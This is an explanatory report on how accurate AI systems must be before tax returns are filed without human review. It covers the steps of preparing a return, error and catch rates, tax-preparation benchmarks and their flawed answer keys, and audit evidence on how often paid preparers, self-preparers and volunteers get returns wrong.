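# How accurate AI must be before it files tax returns without human review

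## How a tax return is prepared, and where AI and human checking come in

On a tax return, a person reports a year's income to the tax authority, claims deductions and credits, and works out the tax still owed or the refund due. In the United States, most individuals use Form 1040 and file it with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Some complete it themselves with software, and others pay a professional preparer. For decades the software did the arithmetic and a human supplied nearly everything else. Since late 2025, several companies have sold AI systems that do much of the human's work too. These systems take in the documents, fill in the forms and produce a draft return, which is completed but unfiled. A taxpayer or a professional should then check the draft before it is filed.

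That check takes time and money. Its value depends on how often drafts are wrong and how many of the mistakes a checker can find. Both vary with the step at which a mistake enters the return.

### The steps of a return

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), a test that the software company Column Tax built for AI models, divides filing into three tasks: collecting documents, entering the information into tax software, and calculating the finished return. Most of the judgement falls in the second task, so it needs splitting further. Take a hotel receptionist who is unmarried, has one child, aged nine, and photographs weddings at weekends.

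She starts by gathering documents. Her employer sends a W-2, the form that reports her wages and the tax withheld from them. An agency that books some of the weddings sends a 1099, the form for payments to people who are not employees. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can extract figures from a photographed form, sort receipts and point out that a bank statement included with last year's return is missing this year. A tax engine is conventional software that computes tax by fixed, coded rules and gives the same output for the same input. It doesn't help gather documents and only works on the numbers it is given. If two couples paid her in cash, there may be no document showing the payments, and only she knows about the money.

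The next step is to collect facts that no form records, such as whether the child lived with her for more than half the year or with his father, and who paid the rent. Her filing status and her claim to the child tax credit depend on these facts, and Bock and colleagues point out that filing status alone affects thousands of later calculations on Form 1040. A tax engine takes the status as an input. A language model can phrase the questions in plain words and follow up on an odd reply, which is an improvement on a tick-box, but it cannot independently check whether the reply is true.

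Then she has to classify each item. The drive to a wedding is a business cost, but the drive to the hotel is not. The new camera is harder to classify because she also takes it on holiday. An engine has a field for each category and accepts whatever someone enters. Language models have changed this step a good deal. Intuit (2025), which makes the consumer tax program TurboTax, announced assistants that sort an unstructured spreadsheet of expenses by IRS guidelines and help customers categorise their income. Even with the right rule, a model needs the share of the camera's use that was for business, which is available only if she remembers it or wrote it down.

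The next step is to apply the tax rules. An engine applies rules its programmers wrote in advance. A language model can find and explain a rule for an unusual case, but it can also get the rule wrong in ways an engine would not. In CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, former Treasury official Julie Siegel said an IRS form headed "No tax on overtime" might lead a model to wrongly treat all overtime pay as untaxed. Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor, said in the same article that government websites still carry guidance for earlier years, which a model can present as current.

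Tax engines handle the calculation step. Developers have built only about a dozen of them, according to Bock and colleagues, because the authorities publish the rules in English and each developer must translate them into code. The arithmetic is easy, but the job is hard because there are many connected rules. A language model that calculates without an engine can get the tax slightly wrong. For 2024, a head of household (the filing status our receptionist would probably claim) with taxable income of $26,000 owed $2,792, since the IRS requires people with taxable income under $100,000 to look the tax up in a table. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, arrived at $2,789 because it applied the percentage brackets, a sensible method that the rules do not allow in this case.

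Newer models have not removed the difference between generative AI and deterministic tax software. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 got at most 66% of test returns exactly right when it worked them out directly, but 100% when it wrote a fixed program, in effect a tax engine, and corrected it against worked examples. Commercial products divide the work the same way. AARP's *Tax Preparers Are Using AI to Help You File Your Returns*, updated for the 2025 season, described Intuit as keeping generative AI out of the calculations, and the products Intuit announced for the 2027 filing season still place its AI agents on top of a deterministic engine. A deterministic engine prevents arithmetic errors but not errors in its inputs, so if it receives the wrong filing status, it will still compute the wrong tax.

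In the last step, the receptionist signs and files the return. The engine produces an electronic file in the IRS's format, and the software transmits it. A language model can explain the draft to her, such as why her refund is smaller than last year's. She confirms that the return accurately describes her year, and she is generally responsible for it, no matter who or what drafted it.

### Three ways to divide the work

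In the oldest arrangement, a person prepares the return with help from AI. For example, the receptionist asks a chatbot whether she can deduct a lens, or her preparer uses AI to research a tax question.

In the newer arrangement, AI prepares the return and a human reviews it. The information company Thomson Reuters launched one such product, Ready to Review, for accounting firms on 15 December 2025 (Beastrom, 2025, *Transforming Busy Season*). Thomson Reuters' *AI-native tax preparation* describes the steps. One AI agent extracts data from the client's documents and last year's return, categorises and verifies it, and passes it to the tax engine. A second agent runs the calculations through the engine and works through the diagnostics, which are the software's warnings about possible problems. The professional first handles the return at the review stage. Only simple returns are fully automated;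 others need a mix of AI and manual input. The reviewer can follow links from the draft back to the source documents (Thomson Reuters, *AI for tax preparation*), and the client then reviews and signs too.

In a system from the start-up TaxGPT (2026), one AI agent operates a tax firm's software through a web browser, a second agent compares the result with the source documents, and a certified public accountant signs off. The company projects that the system will save 45 minutes per return and let a firm review five times as many returns.

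In the third arrangement, unaided filing, AI prepares the return and no human checks it for correctness before it is filed. The filing is still unaided if a human presses the button to submit it. A second AI agent may well find errors, but its review does not count as human review.

The second and third arrangements differ less than their labels suggest. Instead (2026), a San Francisco software company, advertises a "zero-touch tax return" in which the AI system extracts the data, fills in the return and reviews it, with human reviewers "signing off in minutes". A few minutes may be plenty for a return with one W-2. For the receptionist's return, it is enough time to compare the wages with the form, but probably not enough to ask about the camera. Instead (2026) later announced that it had completed government testing to file and print returns in every US jurisdiction, but this does not show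 that the drafts are right. Neither Instead nor TaxGPT gave an error rate for its drafts in these announcements. A competitor, Magnetic, offers an accuracy guarantee for an agent that it claims can handle almost all the preparation of a 1040, according to *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026). A guarantee moves some of the cost of a mistake to the seller but does not show how often mistakes happen.

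To review a draft, someone has to compare it with something outside it (the documents, the facts of the year, the rules) and be ready to change it. Clicking "submit" doesn't meet that standard, because it shows only that someone authorised the filing. Suppose the software has wrongly put the receptionist down as head of household. The final screen shows her a refund that looks reasonable. To catch the error, she would have to find the filing status, know what it requires and count the nights her son spent at his father's.

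Automated checks before submission can catch some errors. In AARP's example, TurboTax's AI check could flag a missing lender name on a mortgage. Credit Karma Tax, which Intuit launched in October 2026, fills in the return in advance and, according to the company, runs thousands of accuracy checks before the user submits it. But if a user never enters cash income, there is no blank field for a check to flag. Intuit's offer to cover penalties and interest applies when a calculation error causes them, and the engine already handles calculation well.

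Intuit also plans a service for certain customers who do their own returns. The customer would prepare the return with AI, and a human expert would review, sign and file it. This would extend the second arrangement to consumers, provided the expert has time to ask questions.

### How many people use AI for their returns

CBS News reported in March 2026 that about 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier. The figures come from Adobe's *The new tax assistant* (2026) and are less reliable than they sound. Adobe, which sells an AI assistant for documents, surveyed 1,010 full-time employees, so the sample leaves out retired people and part-time workers. Its account of the results sometimes refers to people who use AI and sometimes to people who plan to. Self-employed filers were 40% of the sample and reported more use than W-2 employees (31% against 22%).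 A sample of only W-2 employees would still have given about 22%, so the mix of respondents explains only a few points of the total.

Other polls give lower numbers. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026) polled 1,200 people in late March and found that 19% had used AI to help prepare their return, 11% for the first time. The share was 30% among those aged 18 to 44 and 6% among those 55 and over. In a February survey of 2,001 Americans commissioned by the data company Qlik (2026), 14% of men and 7% of women had used AI for tax help or planned to. Willingness to rely on AI may even have fallen. Accounting Today's *Fewer taxpayers trust AI for tax prep* reports that 37% of 2,003 consumers would consider trusting it over a professional to file their taxes, down from 43% in 2025.

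Most of this use looks like the first arrangement. The most common purposes in the Bipartisan Policy Center poll, which counted planned as well as actual use, were answering questions about tax rules (20%), choosing deductions (18%) and checking a return for errors (also 18%), where the AI reviews the human's work. In *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes*, an opinion piece for accountants, Cutajar (2026) complained that nobody is checking the work. He may be right about some filers, but the poll percentages don't distinguish people who asked a chatbot one question from people who filed whatever it produced. Use inside firms is even harder to estimate. TaxGPT claims more than 70,000 users across the accounting profession, but that figure covers its whole platform, and its preparation agent was new in March 2026.

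### Doing a return and doing it reliably

In May 2025, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, whether a model would be able to do his taxes autonomously within a year, including going through his receipts and deciding which Amazon purchases were business expenses. Bricken answered that if you asked it to do your taxes, it would do them. Douglas expected it to be able to click through TurboTax but thought it might well miss something, and he did not expect it to do the job "with a high degree of trust". When Patel moved the date to the end of 2026, Douglas was confident that a model could handle receipts for company expense reports, but said a whole tax return would depend on whether anyone at an AI lab cared enough to train a model to interpret the tax code.

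Patel objected that he would get a typical return right, and that a person can at least say which items they are unsure about. Bricken replied that he had overpaid his own taxes as a graduate student. Douglas thought models could flag doubtful items by the end of 2026, though he expected it would be tricky to do this consistently.

The first half of the forecast has held up. TaxGPT's agent, launched in March 2026, opens tax software in a browser and fills in the return, which is very nearly what Douglas described. The second half is harder to score because "a high degree of trust" is not a measurable level, but three rates can be used to quantify it.

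Call a mistake a material error if it changes the tax owed, the refund or a legally required disclosure. (The three-dollar slip with the tax table counts.) The draft error rate, *p*, is the share of drafts that contain at least one material error before review. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of those erroneous drafts that review finds and corrects. The residual error rate is the share of returns still wrong when filed. If 10 drafts in 100 are wrong and the reviewer catches 8 of them, 2 go to the tax authority wrong:

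residual error rate = *p* × (1 − *d*) = 10% × (1 − 0.8) = 2%

The formula assumes that the reviewer introduces no new errors. Without human review, *d* is zero and the residual error rate is *p*. A system that gets 2 drafts in 100 wrong and files them unchecked therefore has the same residual error rate as one that gets 10 in 100 wrong and has a reviewer who catches 8 of them. If the reviewer approves drafts without checking them, all 10 errors remain.

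The catch rate also depends on what information the reviewer has. If two of the ten wrong drafts omit cash that no document records, a reviewer who works only from the documents can catch at most eight. To catch the other two, she has to ask the taxpayer.

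## What counts as a correct return, and how often AI systems produce one

The draft error rate is the share of draft returns that are wrong, so measuring it means judging each draft as right or wrong. Most tests of AI systems do this by comparing the draft with a gold return, the answer key for that test case. The tests differ in how much of the return they compare, so the same set of drafts can score over 90% on one measure and under 40% on another.

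### Four measures of accuracy

Field accuracy is the share of individual entries that match the return used as the answer key. Final-result accuracy is the share of returns that show the right refund or balance due. Whole-return accuracy is the share of returns with every scored field right. Dollar error is the difference between the refund or balance due on the draft and the correct amount, and testers usually average it over all their cases.

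Suppose the receptionist's return has 50 fields and the software gets each of them right 99% of the time. If a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, the chance that the whole return is right is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

With one field in 100 wrong, about 39 returns in 100 contain an error. For 99 returns in 100 to be error-free, the software would have to get about 99.98% of fields right.

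Errors on a tax return cluster because the form carries numbers forward. A wrong wage figure also makes total income, taxable income and the tax wrong. The wrong lines are therefore concentrated in fewer returns, and more returns are perfect than if errors were independent. In the 2025 TaxCalcBench results published by Bock and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 81% of lines and 32% of returns exactly right. With independent errors, even ten-line returns would have been perfect only 12% of the time. Some of the difference between 12% and 32% probably comes from easy cases that the model nearly always got right.

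Errors can also cluster across returns. When Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a fixed program for tax year 2024, one version got 91% of cells right but only 35% of returns. The main cause was one wrong formula on the refund line, which made every return with a refund incorrect.

A return can also have a wrong field and still reach the right final result. In one TaxCalcBench case, a taxpayer earned $1,222 of interest and paid a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the penalty from the interest and reported $10 of interest. The rules require the full $1,222 on the interest line and the penalty as a deduction on a separate schedule. By itself, this error doesn't change adjusted gross income, since the $1,212 is subtracted either way, but the interest line no longer matches what the bank reported to the IRS.

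Neither whole-return accuracy nor final-result accuracy directly gives the draft error rate, *p*. Whole-return accuracy counts some harmless mistakes as errors, while final-result accuracy misses faulty disclosures that leave the tax unchanged. If the scored fields include everything the law requires, *p* lies between the error rates from these two measures.

An average dollar error is even less useful for estimating *p*. If ten returns are each off by $2,000, the average error is $2,000 and every return is wrong. The average is the same if nine returns are correct and one is off by $20,000.

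### The direction and the cause of an error

An average of absolute errors also treats overpayments and underpayments alike, although different people bear the loss. If the draft leaves out the receptionist's camera, she overpays and may never find out. If it leaves out the cash from two weddings, she underpays, and the public loses the money unless the IRS finds the income. An average of signed errors lets the two cancel out, so it could be near zero for software that is often wrong in both directions.

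The cause of an error determines how to fix it. Suppose a draft return wrongly lists the receptionist as a head of household. The software may have a fact wrong, recording that her son lived with her when he lived mostly with his father. Or it may have the correct number of nights but misapply the rule. The draft shows the same refund in both cases. Better knowledge of tax law would fix only the second error. Fixing the first requires asking the taxpayer, and a test that supplies all the facts cannot detect that kind of error.

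Conventional software can also fail to ask about tax relief that a filer qualifies for. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of free filing programs for tax year 2005 by the National Taxpayer Advocate, the IRS's internal ombudsman. The study used four invented taxpayers, some of whom qualified for relief that Congress had passed after Hurricane Katrina. Several programs never asked about that relief, so a real taxpayer in the same position would have missed it even if the arithmetic was flawless.

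Some disagreements with an answer key are not mistakes. The receptionist may deduct the business share of her camera, but if she kept poor records, one careful preparer might put it at 60% and another at 70%. University examiners handle this uncertainty by marking the reasoning. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, splits the reference answers to 115 university exam questions into separate legal statements, so that a sound but incomplete argument earns partial credit. The receptionist has to enter one number on her tax return, which has no room for such an argument.

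Tests of complete returns mostly avoid ambiguity by inventing taxpayers whose facts lead to one answer. Even so, Bock and colleagues mention that the rounding rules occasionally allow more than one correct amount. Little testing has measured how AI systems handle real grey areas.

### Who decides the right answer

Bock and colleagues point out that neither the IRS nor the states provide an answer key. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, in which a tester can run a program but has no independent source for the correct output. According to Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, working out the right result for even one taxpayer takes legal and accounting expertise, and privacy concerns prevent testers from getting real returns.

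Test makers write their own answer keys. Column Tax's analysts wrote the cases in TaxCalcBench by hand, and the company's tax engine verified them. A model's return counts as correct if it matches Column Tax's answer. This is a reasonable standard, but tax engines have bugs too. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which the filing service TaxSlayer blocked eligible people from claiming a health insurance credit.

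Reviews of answer keys have found errors in them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) re-examined the 300 tax cases in RuleArena, a test of whether models can follow written rules. The program behind the answer key had let line 22 of Form 1040, the tax left after certain credits, go below zero, which the form does not allow. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 answers, which can raise or lower a model's score by up to nine percentage points. The scoring software also took the first amount "owed" or "overpaid" that it found in a response, even if the model reached a different conclusion later.

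Han and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen cells of a tax program written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions. They proved 43 equivalent. Six of the other seven were the model's mistakes. In the seventh, the reference was wrong because it gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a $400,000 amount where the instructions specify $200,000.

A faulty answer key may also limit how high scores can go. The testing company Vals AI has retired *TaxEval*, its set of more than 1,500 tax questions, because it considers the test saturated, meaning that the test no longer usefully separates new models. The top score was only 80.38%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, scored 74.8%. Models' tax knowledge has surely improved more than that. The questions that models still miss may be very hard, but some of the reference answers may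 also be wrong, or the AI model that judges the responses may make mistakes.

One of the sample questions that Vals has published appears to have a wrong answer. A married man with $300,000 of other income in 2023 received $20,000 of taxable interest and made a $40,000 profit on an artwork. The published answer is that he owes $18,280 on his investments, made up of 24% of the interest ($4,800), 28% of the profit ($11,200) and an extra 3.8% of both ($2,280). But 28% is the maximum rate on collectibles. Someone whose ordinary rate is 24%, the rate used for the interest, pays 24% on the profit too, which brings the total to $16,680. The published answer therefore appears to be $1,600 too high, and a model that applied the rule correctly would have lost the point.

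TaxEval tests answers to questions and does not require a return. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a test of corporate tax research, does not require one either, but its category scores are informative. As of September 2026, the best model scored 88% on numbers and calculations, while no model scored above 74% on forms and filings.

### Testing without an answer key

Metamorphic testing can sometimes reveal a program's errors when the correct answer is unknown. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes consistently.

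US law gives blind people a larger standard deduction, so a blind taxpayer cannot owe more than a sighted taxpayer who is otherwise identical. A tester can run both through the software and compare the results. If the blind taxpayer's bill is higher, at least one of the results is wrong, and the tester has found a bug without working out the correct tax for either person.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote 16 rules of this kind for tax year 2020 with help from tax experts. Their tool, TenForty, generated tens of thousands of cases and ran them through OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax program. The 2020 version failed every test of the income limit for the earned income tax credit, which is for low and moderate earners. In most cases it also let married people who filed separately claim the credit, which the law did not allow that year.

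A program can pass such comparisons and still be wrong. One comparison checks that tax never falls as income rises. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues imagine a program that passes this test but taxes all income at a flat 12%. For a single person with $20,000 of taxable income, it charges $2,400 instead of the correct $2,168, because it ignores the 10% rate on the first $11,600. They propose comparing several incomes at once to check how fast the tax grows. For example, a tester can choose two incomes just below a bracket boundary and one just above it, then check that the rate jumps at the boundary.

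The method could help test AI drafts, where gold returns are expensive, but it doesn't estimate *p*. A failed comparison proves that something is wrong, but two returns can pass if both are wrong in the same way. Because language models can give different outputs for the same input, a tester would have to run each version several times to tell a misunderstood rule from random variation.

### TaxCalcBench in 2025 and 2026

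When Column Tax released TaxCalcBench in July 2025, every model got fewer than a third of the returns right. The test covered only federal tax for 51 invented taxpayers in tax year 2024, most with simple tax situations. Each model received all the facts it needed as labelled data and had to calculate the return. The scoring program checked the most important lines of Form 1040. The strict score required each of those lines to match exactly, and the lenient score allowed a difference of up to $5 per line.

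Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 32% of returns strictly correct and 52% correct under the lenient rule. Claude Opus 4 got 27% and 43%. More computing time for reasoning helped Opus 4, which got only 8% strictly correct at its lowest setting, but made no real difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The tax table mistake behind the receptionist's $3 discrepancy affected 15–20% of cases and caused much of the gap between the two scores. The models also misjudged eligibility, for instance for the child tax credit. The largest group of errors came from other calculations, especially on supporting forms. On the form for health insurance subsidies, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented some of the line descriptions and used the 2024 poverty line of $15,060 instead of the 2023 figure of $14,580, which the 2024 form requires. The wrong subsidy then carried through another schedule into the main return.

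Han and colleagues published newer scores in October 2026, using TaxCalcBench cases for tax year 2025. The table shows scores for models that calculated the returns directly, without first writing a program.

| Model | Lines or cells correct | Returns correct, lenient | Returns correct, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, tax year 2024 (Bock and colleagues) | 81% | 52% | 32% |
| GPT-6, tax year 2025 (Han and colleagues) | 83% | 54% | 38% |
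| GPT-6 with web search | 89% | 78% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 89% | 76% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with web search | 84% | 64% | 48% |

GPT-6 without web search did barely better than the best model of 2025. The comparison is rough because the cases differ, but a likely reason is that GPT-6 lacked information about the current rules. Congress changed the law for 2025, including raising the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes. Web search gives a model access to the new rules, though it could also lead the model to the answers if they are online. With search, GPT-6's share of correct cells rose by only 5 percentage points, but its share of correct returns rose by 28 points, because when few errors remain, avoiding one can make a whole return correct.

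GPT-6 achieved a perfect score by writing a program, but the tests with and without a program may not have used the same returns. Scores without a program move in steps of 2 percentage points and scores with one in steps of 2.5, which would fit 50 and 40 returns respectively, although the paper describes 51. Debugging also raised some models' scores substantially. Claude Opus 5.5 got 52.5% of returns right with the first program it wrote and 95% after debugging it.

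### TaxLab, where the agent has to ask

TaxCalcBench cannot measure whether a system would notice a missing fact. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, designed *TaxLab* to include that task. Its results date from autumn 2026, and the paper is still under review.

The lab began by turning federal tax law into rules that a computer can execute. Each rule fills in one field of a form and lists the facts it needs, when it applies and its official source. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxBench*, an earlier outline of the same project from July 2026, set a target of just over 500 rules. The finished system has 3,142 rules covering 63 tax issues, and a certified public accountant (CPA) checked each rule against its source.

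A CPA then designed ten taxpayers for tax year 2025, and a language model added facts so that more of the rules would apply, which produced 55 cases. Running the rules on a case produces its gold return and a record of how each figure was derived. A CPA reviewed all the cases and gold returns. A typical pair of cases has only about a fifth of its issues or rules in common.

The agent being tested receives some of the taxpayer's facts, a fixed collection of IRS guidance, an empty workbook for the return and the tools to edit it. It must get the rest of the facts by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. For example, an agent that asked the receptionist only about her wages would not learn about the weddings. The agent has 30 minutes for each case.

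TaxLab reports three measures. Final-return accuracy measures whether the outcome on Form 1040 matches the gold return. Field accuracy covers important fields that a CPA selected. A perfect filing requires all of those fields to be right.

Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of perfect filings, at 64.0%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest final-return accuracy (81.8%) and field accuracy (91.9%). These scores come from two models, so together they do not describe any one system's performance.

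They do put limits on the draft error rate. No model got more than 81.8% of the final results right, so each of the nine got at least 18% wrong. For Claude Opus 5.5, *p* was therefore at least 18%, and at most 36% if the selected fields include everything material. At either rate, filing these drafts without review would have sent many wrong returns to the IRS.

Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was 5.2 times its average. That deduction covers only expenses above a certain percentage of income, so it depends on the income figure as well as the bills. Weaker models made mistakes across a wider range of issues. If the best models keep failing on a few recognisable issues, a firm could send returns with those issues to a human. But this pattern comes from 55 invented cases, so it is only a starting point for such a rule, and a newer model may fail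 on different issues.

Access to the IRS guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect filings by 7.3 percentage points, a much smaller gain than web search produced on TaxCalcBench.

The lab has promised to publish the cases, gold returns and scoring programs. Until it does, outsiders cannot check its answer key as others checked RuleArena's.

### Chatbots and source documents

Ordinary users are more likely to upload their forms to a chatbot than to set up an agent with a workbook. The New York Times tried this in early 2026 with Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, using eight fictional taxpayers from TaxSlayer's training materials. The chatbots missed the correct refund or balance due by more than $2,000 on average. They got some calculations wrong even when they had all the necessary forms.

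The article, reprinted as The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), omits the model versions behind that average, the share of returns that were correct and the size of the largest error. It also does not separate overpayments from underpayments, though it mentions that Claude calculated too small a refund for one fictional taxpayer. In another case, Claude detected that an IRS form was missing, downloaded it and calculated the refund correctly.

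The most advanced models did better when the reporters sorted every item by the IRS document it belonged to, which few taxpayers could do themselves. The Star contrasts the chatbots with tax software that asks people about their lives, such as whether they have a child in day care, and puts the answers in the right forms.

micro1's *Realm*, a test by an AI data company, shows where the work goes wrong when a model has to start from documents. The models receive realistic W-2s, 1099s and investment statements, and must decide which forms to complete. Tax professionals wrote at least 20 checks for each case. In April 2026 three models passed about 50% of the checks on copying a figure to the right line, 40% of those on intermediate totals and 23% of those on final amounts such as tax and refunds.

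A tax engine would remove some of the later errors but none of the early ones, so the early stage matters more for current products. A 50% pass rate there is poor, but the figure is out of date because the breakdown covers GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors. micro1 also has a commercial interest in showing what models still need to learn.

### Getting the same answer twice

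A single score does not measure whether the software would produce the same return again, so testers use two measures based on repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of cases in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share in which all *k* succeed. GPT-5.4's best result on Realm was a pass@3 of 28%. That figure overstates how useful the model would be in practice, because a taxpayer with three different drafts and no answer key cannot tell which to file.

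Bock and colleagues ran every TaxCalcBench case four times at each setting. As they counted more runs, the share of returns that a model got right every time fell, so some of its successes were partly luck. Chatbots are also inconsistent on simple tax questions. Woock reports in *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* that the consumer finance site NerdWallet asked three of them the same questions several times and got different answers.

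The most dramatic figures come from *TaxBench*, a test by Rivet, an accounting firm that builds its own AI tools. The test is unrelated to Columbia's project. GPT-5.5 Pro answered 84.2% of tax knowledge questions correctly on the first attempt, and Rivet puts its chance of answering correctly five times in a row at 42.3%. But 0.842 to the fifth power is 0.423, and the other five-run scores follow the same pattern, so they appear to come from a formula that treats every question as equally difficult.

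The share of questions a model gets right in all five of five runs depends heavily on how much the questions differ in difficulty. A model that always got the same 84 questions out of 100 right, and always failed the other 16, would still score 84% on this measure. With a first-attempt score of 84.2%, the real five-run figure could be anywhere from 42% to 84%. Rivet is right that one success is weak evidence of reliability, but its numbers probably overstate the drop.

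Variation between runs can help a reviewer find mistakes. If a system prepares the receptionist's return five times and two of the drafts give her a different filing status, the reviewer knows to check it. Comparing drafts won't reveal a mistake that appears in all five. Different systems can also make the same mistake. Rivet describes a client who asked three chatbots whether New York follows a federal tax break on the sale of certain start-up shares. All three wrongly answered that it does not, and the client was already pricing moving trucks to leave the state.

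This limits the common shortcut of treating agreement as a sign of correctness. In *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025) had models write several versions of a tax program and, without an answer key, ranked them partly by how often each one agreed with the majority. This is a sensible way to discard odd results, but it can't reveal an error that all the versions share, as with the client whose three chatbots agreed.

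### How far the scores apply to real returns

TaxCalcBench, the best-known test, measures how well AI calculates a return from documents that have already been read and classified. Tax products generally use AI to read and classify the documents and leave the calculation to a tax engine. The benchmark's failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than a real product's.

TaxLab comes closer because the agent has to discover facts, but the agent fills in a workbook rather than operating a commercial engine. TaxLab's simulated taxpayer also answers questions more reliably than most people would. The receptionist may not remember how many nights her son spent at his father's, or may misunderstand the question. The tests also provide different legal sources. TaxLab supplies IRS guidance, while *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) gives the model the statutes.

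Real tax documents are messier than test files. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* cites a Bloomberg report in which tax professionals complained that chatbots often misread K-1s, which report a partner's share of a business's income, and 1099s. The complaint includes no error rate. A public test would need real scans, including poor photographs and handwritten corrections, but privacy makes these hard to share.

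Another gap is that TaxLab, the original TaxCalcBench and the New York Times test cover only the federal return, although forty-two states and the District of Columbia tax income. Han and colleagues say their later set of cases includes some state returns. Rivet found that models consistently struggled with state and local questions. If Rivet is right, testing only the federal return underestimates how often a taxpayer's complete filing would contain an error.

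The choice of cases probably has the opposite effect. Columbia's researchers selected theirs to cover as many tax issues as possible, so difficult deductions appear far more often than in ordinary returns. Many people have one job, one W-2 and no deductions to work out, and a system that fails on a third of TaxLab's cases might do much better on their returns. To estimate *p* for a particular group, a tester would have to draw cases in proportion to the returns that group files and score each type of return separately. With only 51 or 55 cases, there would be too few of each type for reliable estimates.

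## How often people get returns wrong, and whether matching them is enough

Every model in TaxLab got at least 18% of final results wrong. People get tax returns wrong too, and an obvious standard for dropping human review is that the software makes no more mistakes than a person would. Applying that standard requires knowing how often people make mistakes, which researchers and auditors have measured for four groups: people who do their own returns, paid preparers, trained volunteers and the staff of tax authorities.

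### Self-preparers and paid preparers

By 18 April 2025, tax professionals had filed 72.5 million returns electronically that year and people doing their own had filed 63.7 million, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025). The Government Accountability Office's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014) compared the two groups using IRS research audits of randomly selected returns for tax years 2006 to 2009. It estimated that 60% of returns from paid preparers and 50% of self-prepared returns had an error that changed the tax due or the refund. Each estimate had a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

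These returns had already been filed, so the figures count only errors that remained after any checking by the taxpayer or preparer. Many of the errors were small, with a median additional tax of $354 on paid preparers' returns and $169 on self-prepared ones. People with complicated returns are more likely to hire a professional, and a preparer who works from a client's wrong facts will file a wrong return, so the ten-point gap does not show that professionals are worse at preparing returns.

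Undercover visits avoid the problem of clients' mistakes, because the investigators know all the facts. In early 2014 GAO sent investigators to 19 randomly selected offices of tax preparation chains in one metropolitan area. Investigators posed as a waitress with cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her, in ten visits, and as a mechanic with a family and some side income in the other nine. GAO had worked out the correct returns beforehand with help from Congress's tax staff.

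Two of the 19 preparers got the refund right, and four more came within $52. The other 13 overstated it by $100 or more, and the worst error was $3,718. Only one preparer understated the refund. Across all 19 visits, refunds averaged about $1,390 too high.

Some of these errors look deliberate. Twelve preparers left out income that was not on a W-2. Two of them showed the mechanic his refund with and without the side income, then omitted the income. The visits tested honesty as well as skill, and an AI system could do better than these preparers just by entering what the client told it.

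Nineteen visits are too few to represent the industry, as GAO warned, and they included no accounting firms or single-office businesses. An earlier round of 19 visits also produced two correct refunds. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit Finds Problems in Most Tax Returns Done by Chain Preparers* (2006) reports that some clients in that round would have received up to $2,000 too much and others over $1,500 too little.

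Accuracy also varies by state. Oregon requires preparers to pass a test and keep up their training. In audits for tax year 2001, the odds that a paid preparer's return was accurate were 72% higher in Oregon than for comparable returns elsewhere. If 40% of returns elsewhere were accurate, about 53% would be accurate in Oregon. GAO notes that this does not prove the rules caused the difference. All this evidence is old, but a later GAO summary, covered in TheTaxBook's *GAO Report on Paid Tax Return Preparers*, still uses the undercover visits and the audit data.

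### Volunteers

The IRS supports a programme in which trained volunteers prepare returns for free, mainly for older people and people on low or moderate incomes. Estimates of the volunteers' accuracy in the same year differ by about 40 percentage points, depending on how it is measured.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, had auditors pose as taxpayers at 39 volunteer tax-preparation sites between February and April 2013. TIGTA's *Inconsistent Adherence to Quality Requirements* (2013) reports that 20 of the 39 returns (51%) were correct. In the IRS's own undercover test that season, 49% of 43 returns were correct. Yet the IRS's quality review, in which its staff check returns volunteers prepared for real clients, put accuracy at 91%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Half of Tax Returns Prepared by IRS Volunteers Completed Incorrectly*.

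The IRS called the undercover sample too small to draw conclusions about volunteers in general. But the agency's own undercover result was just as low, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between undercover tests and quality reviews. The undercover cases were probably harder, since two of TIGTA's three scenarios involved a child, while most of the volunteers' clients claim no dependents. A quality reviewer also sees only the client's documents and the interview sheet, so she can miss a fact that the volunteer never asked about and that an undercover auditor would already know.

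The 2025 quality review was even more favourable. The IRS's *Quality Statistical Sample Review Results for SPEC Partners and Employees* (2025) found that 127 of 133 returns were accurate, for a weighted estimate of 95.77% (90% confidence interval 89.83% to 98.74%). The IRS had planned to review 330 returns but reviewed fewer because it cut staff travel in February. The sample also left out new sites and very small ones.

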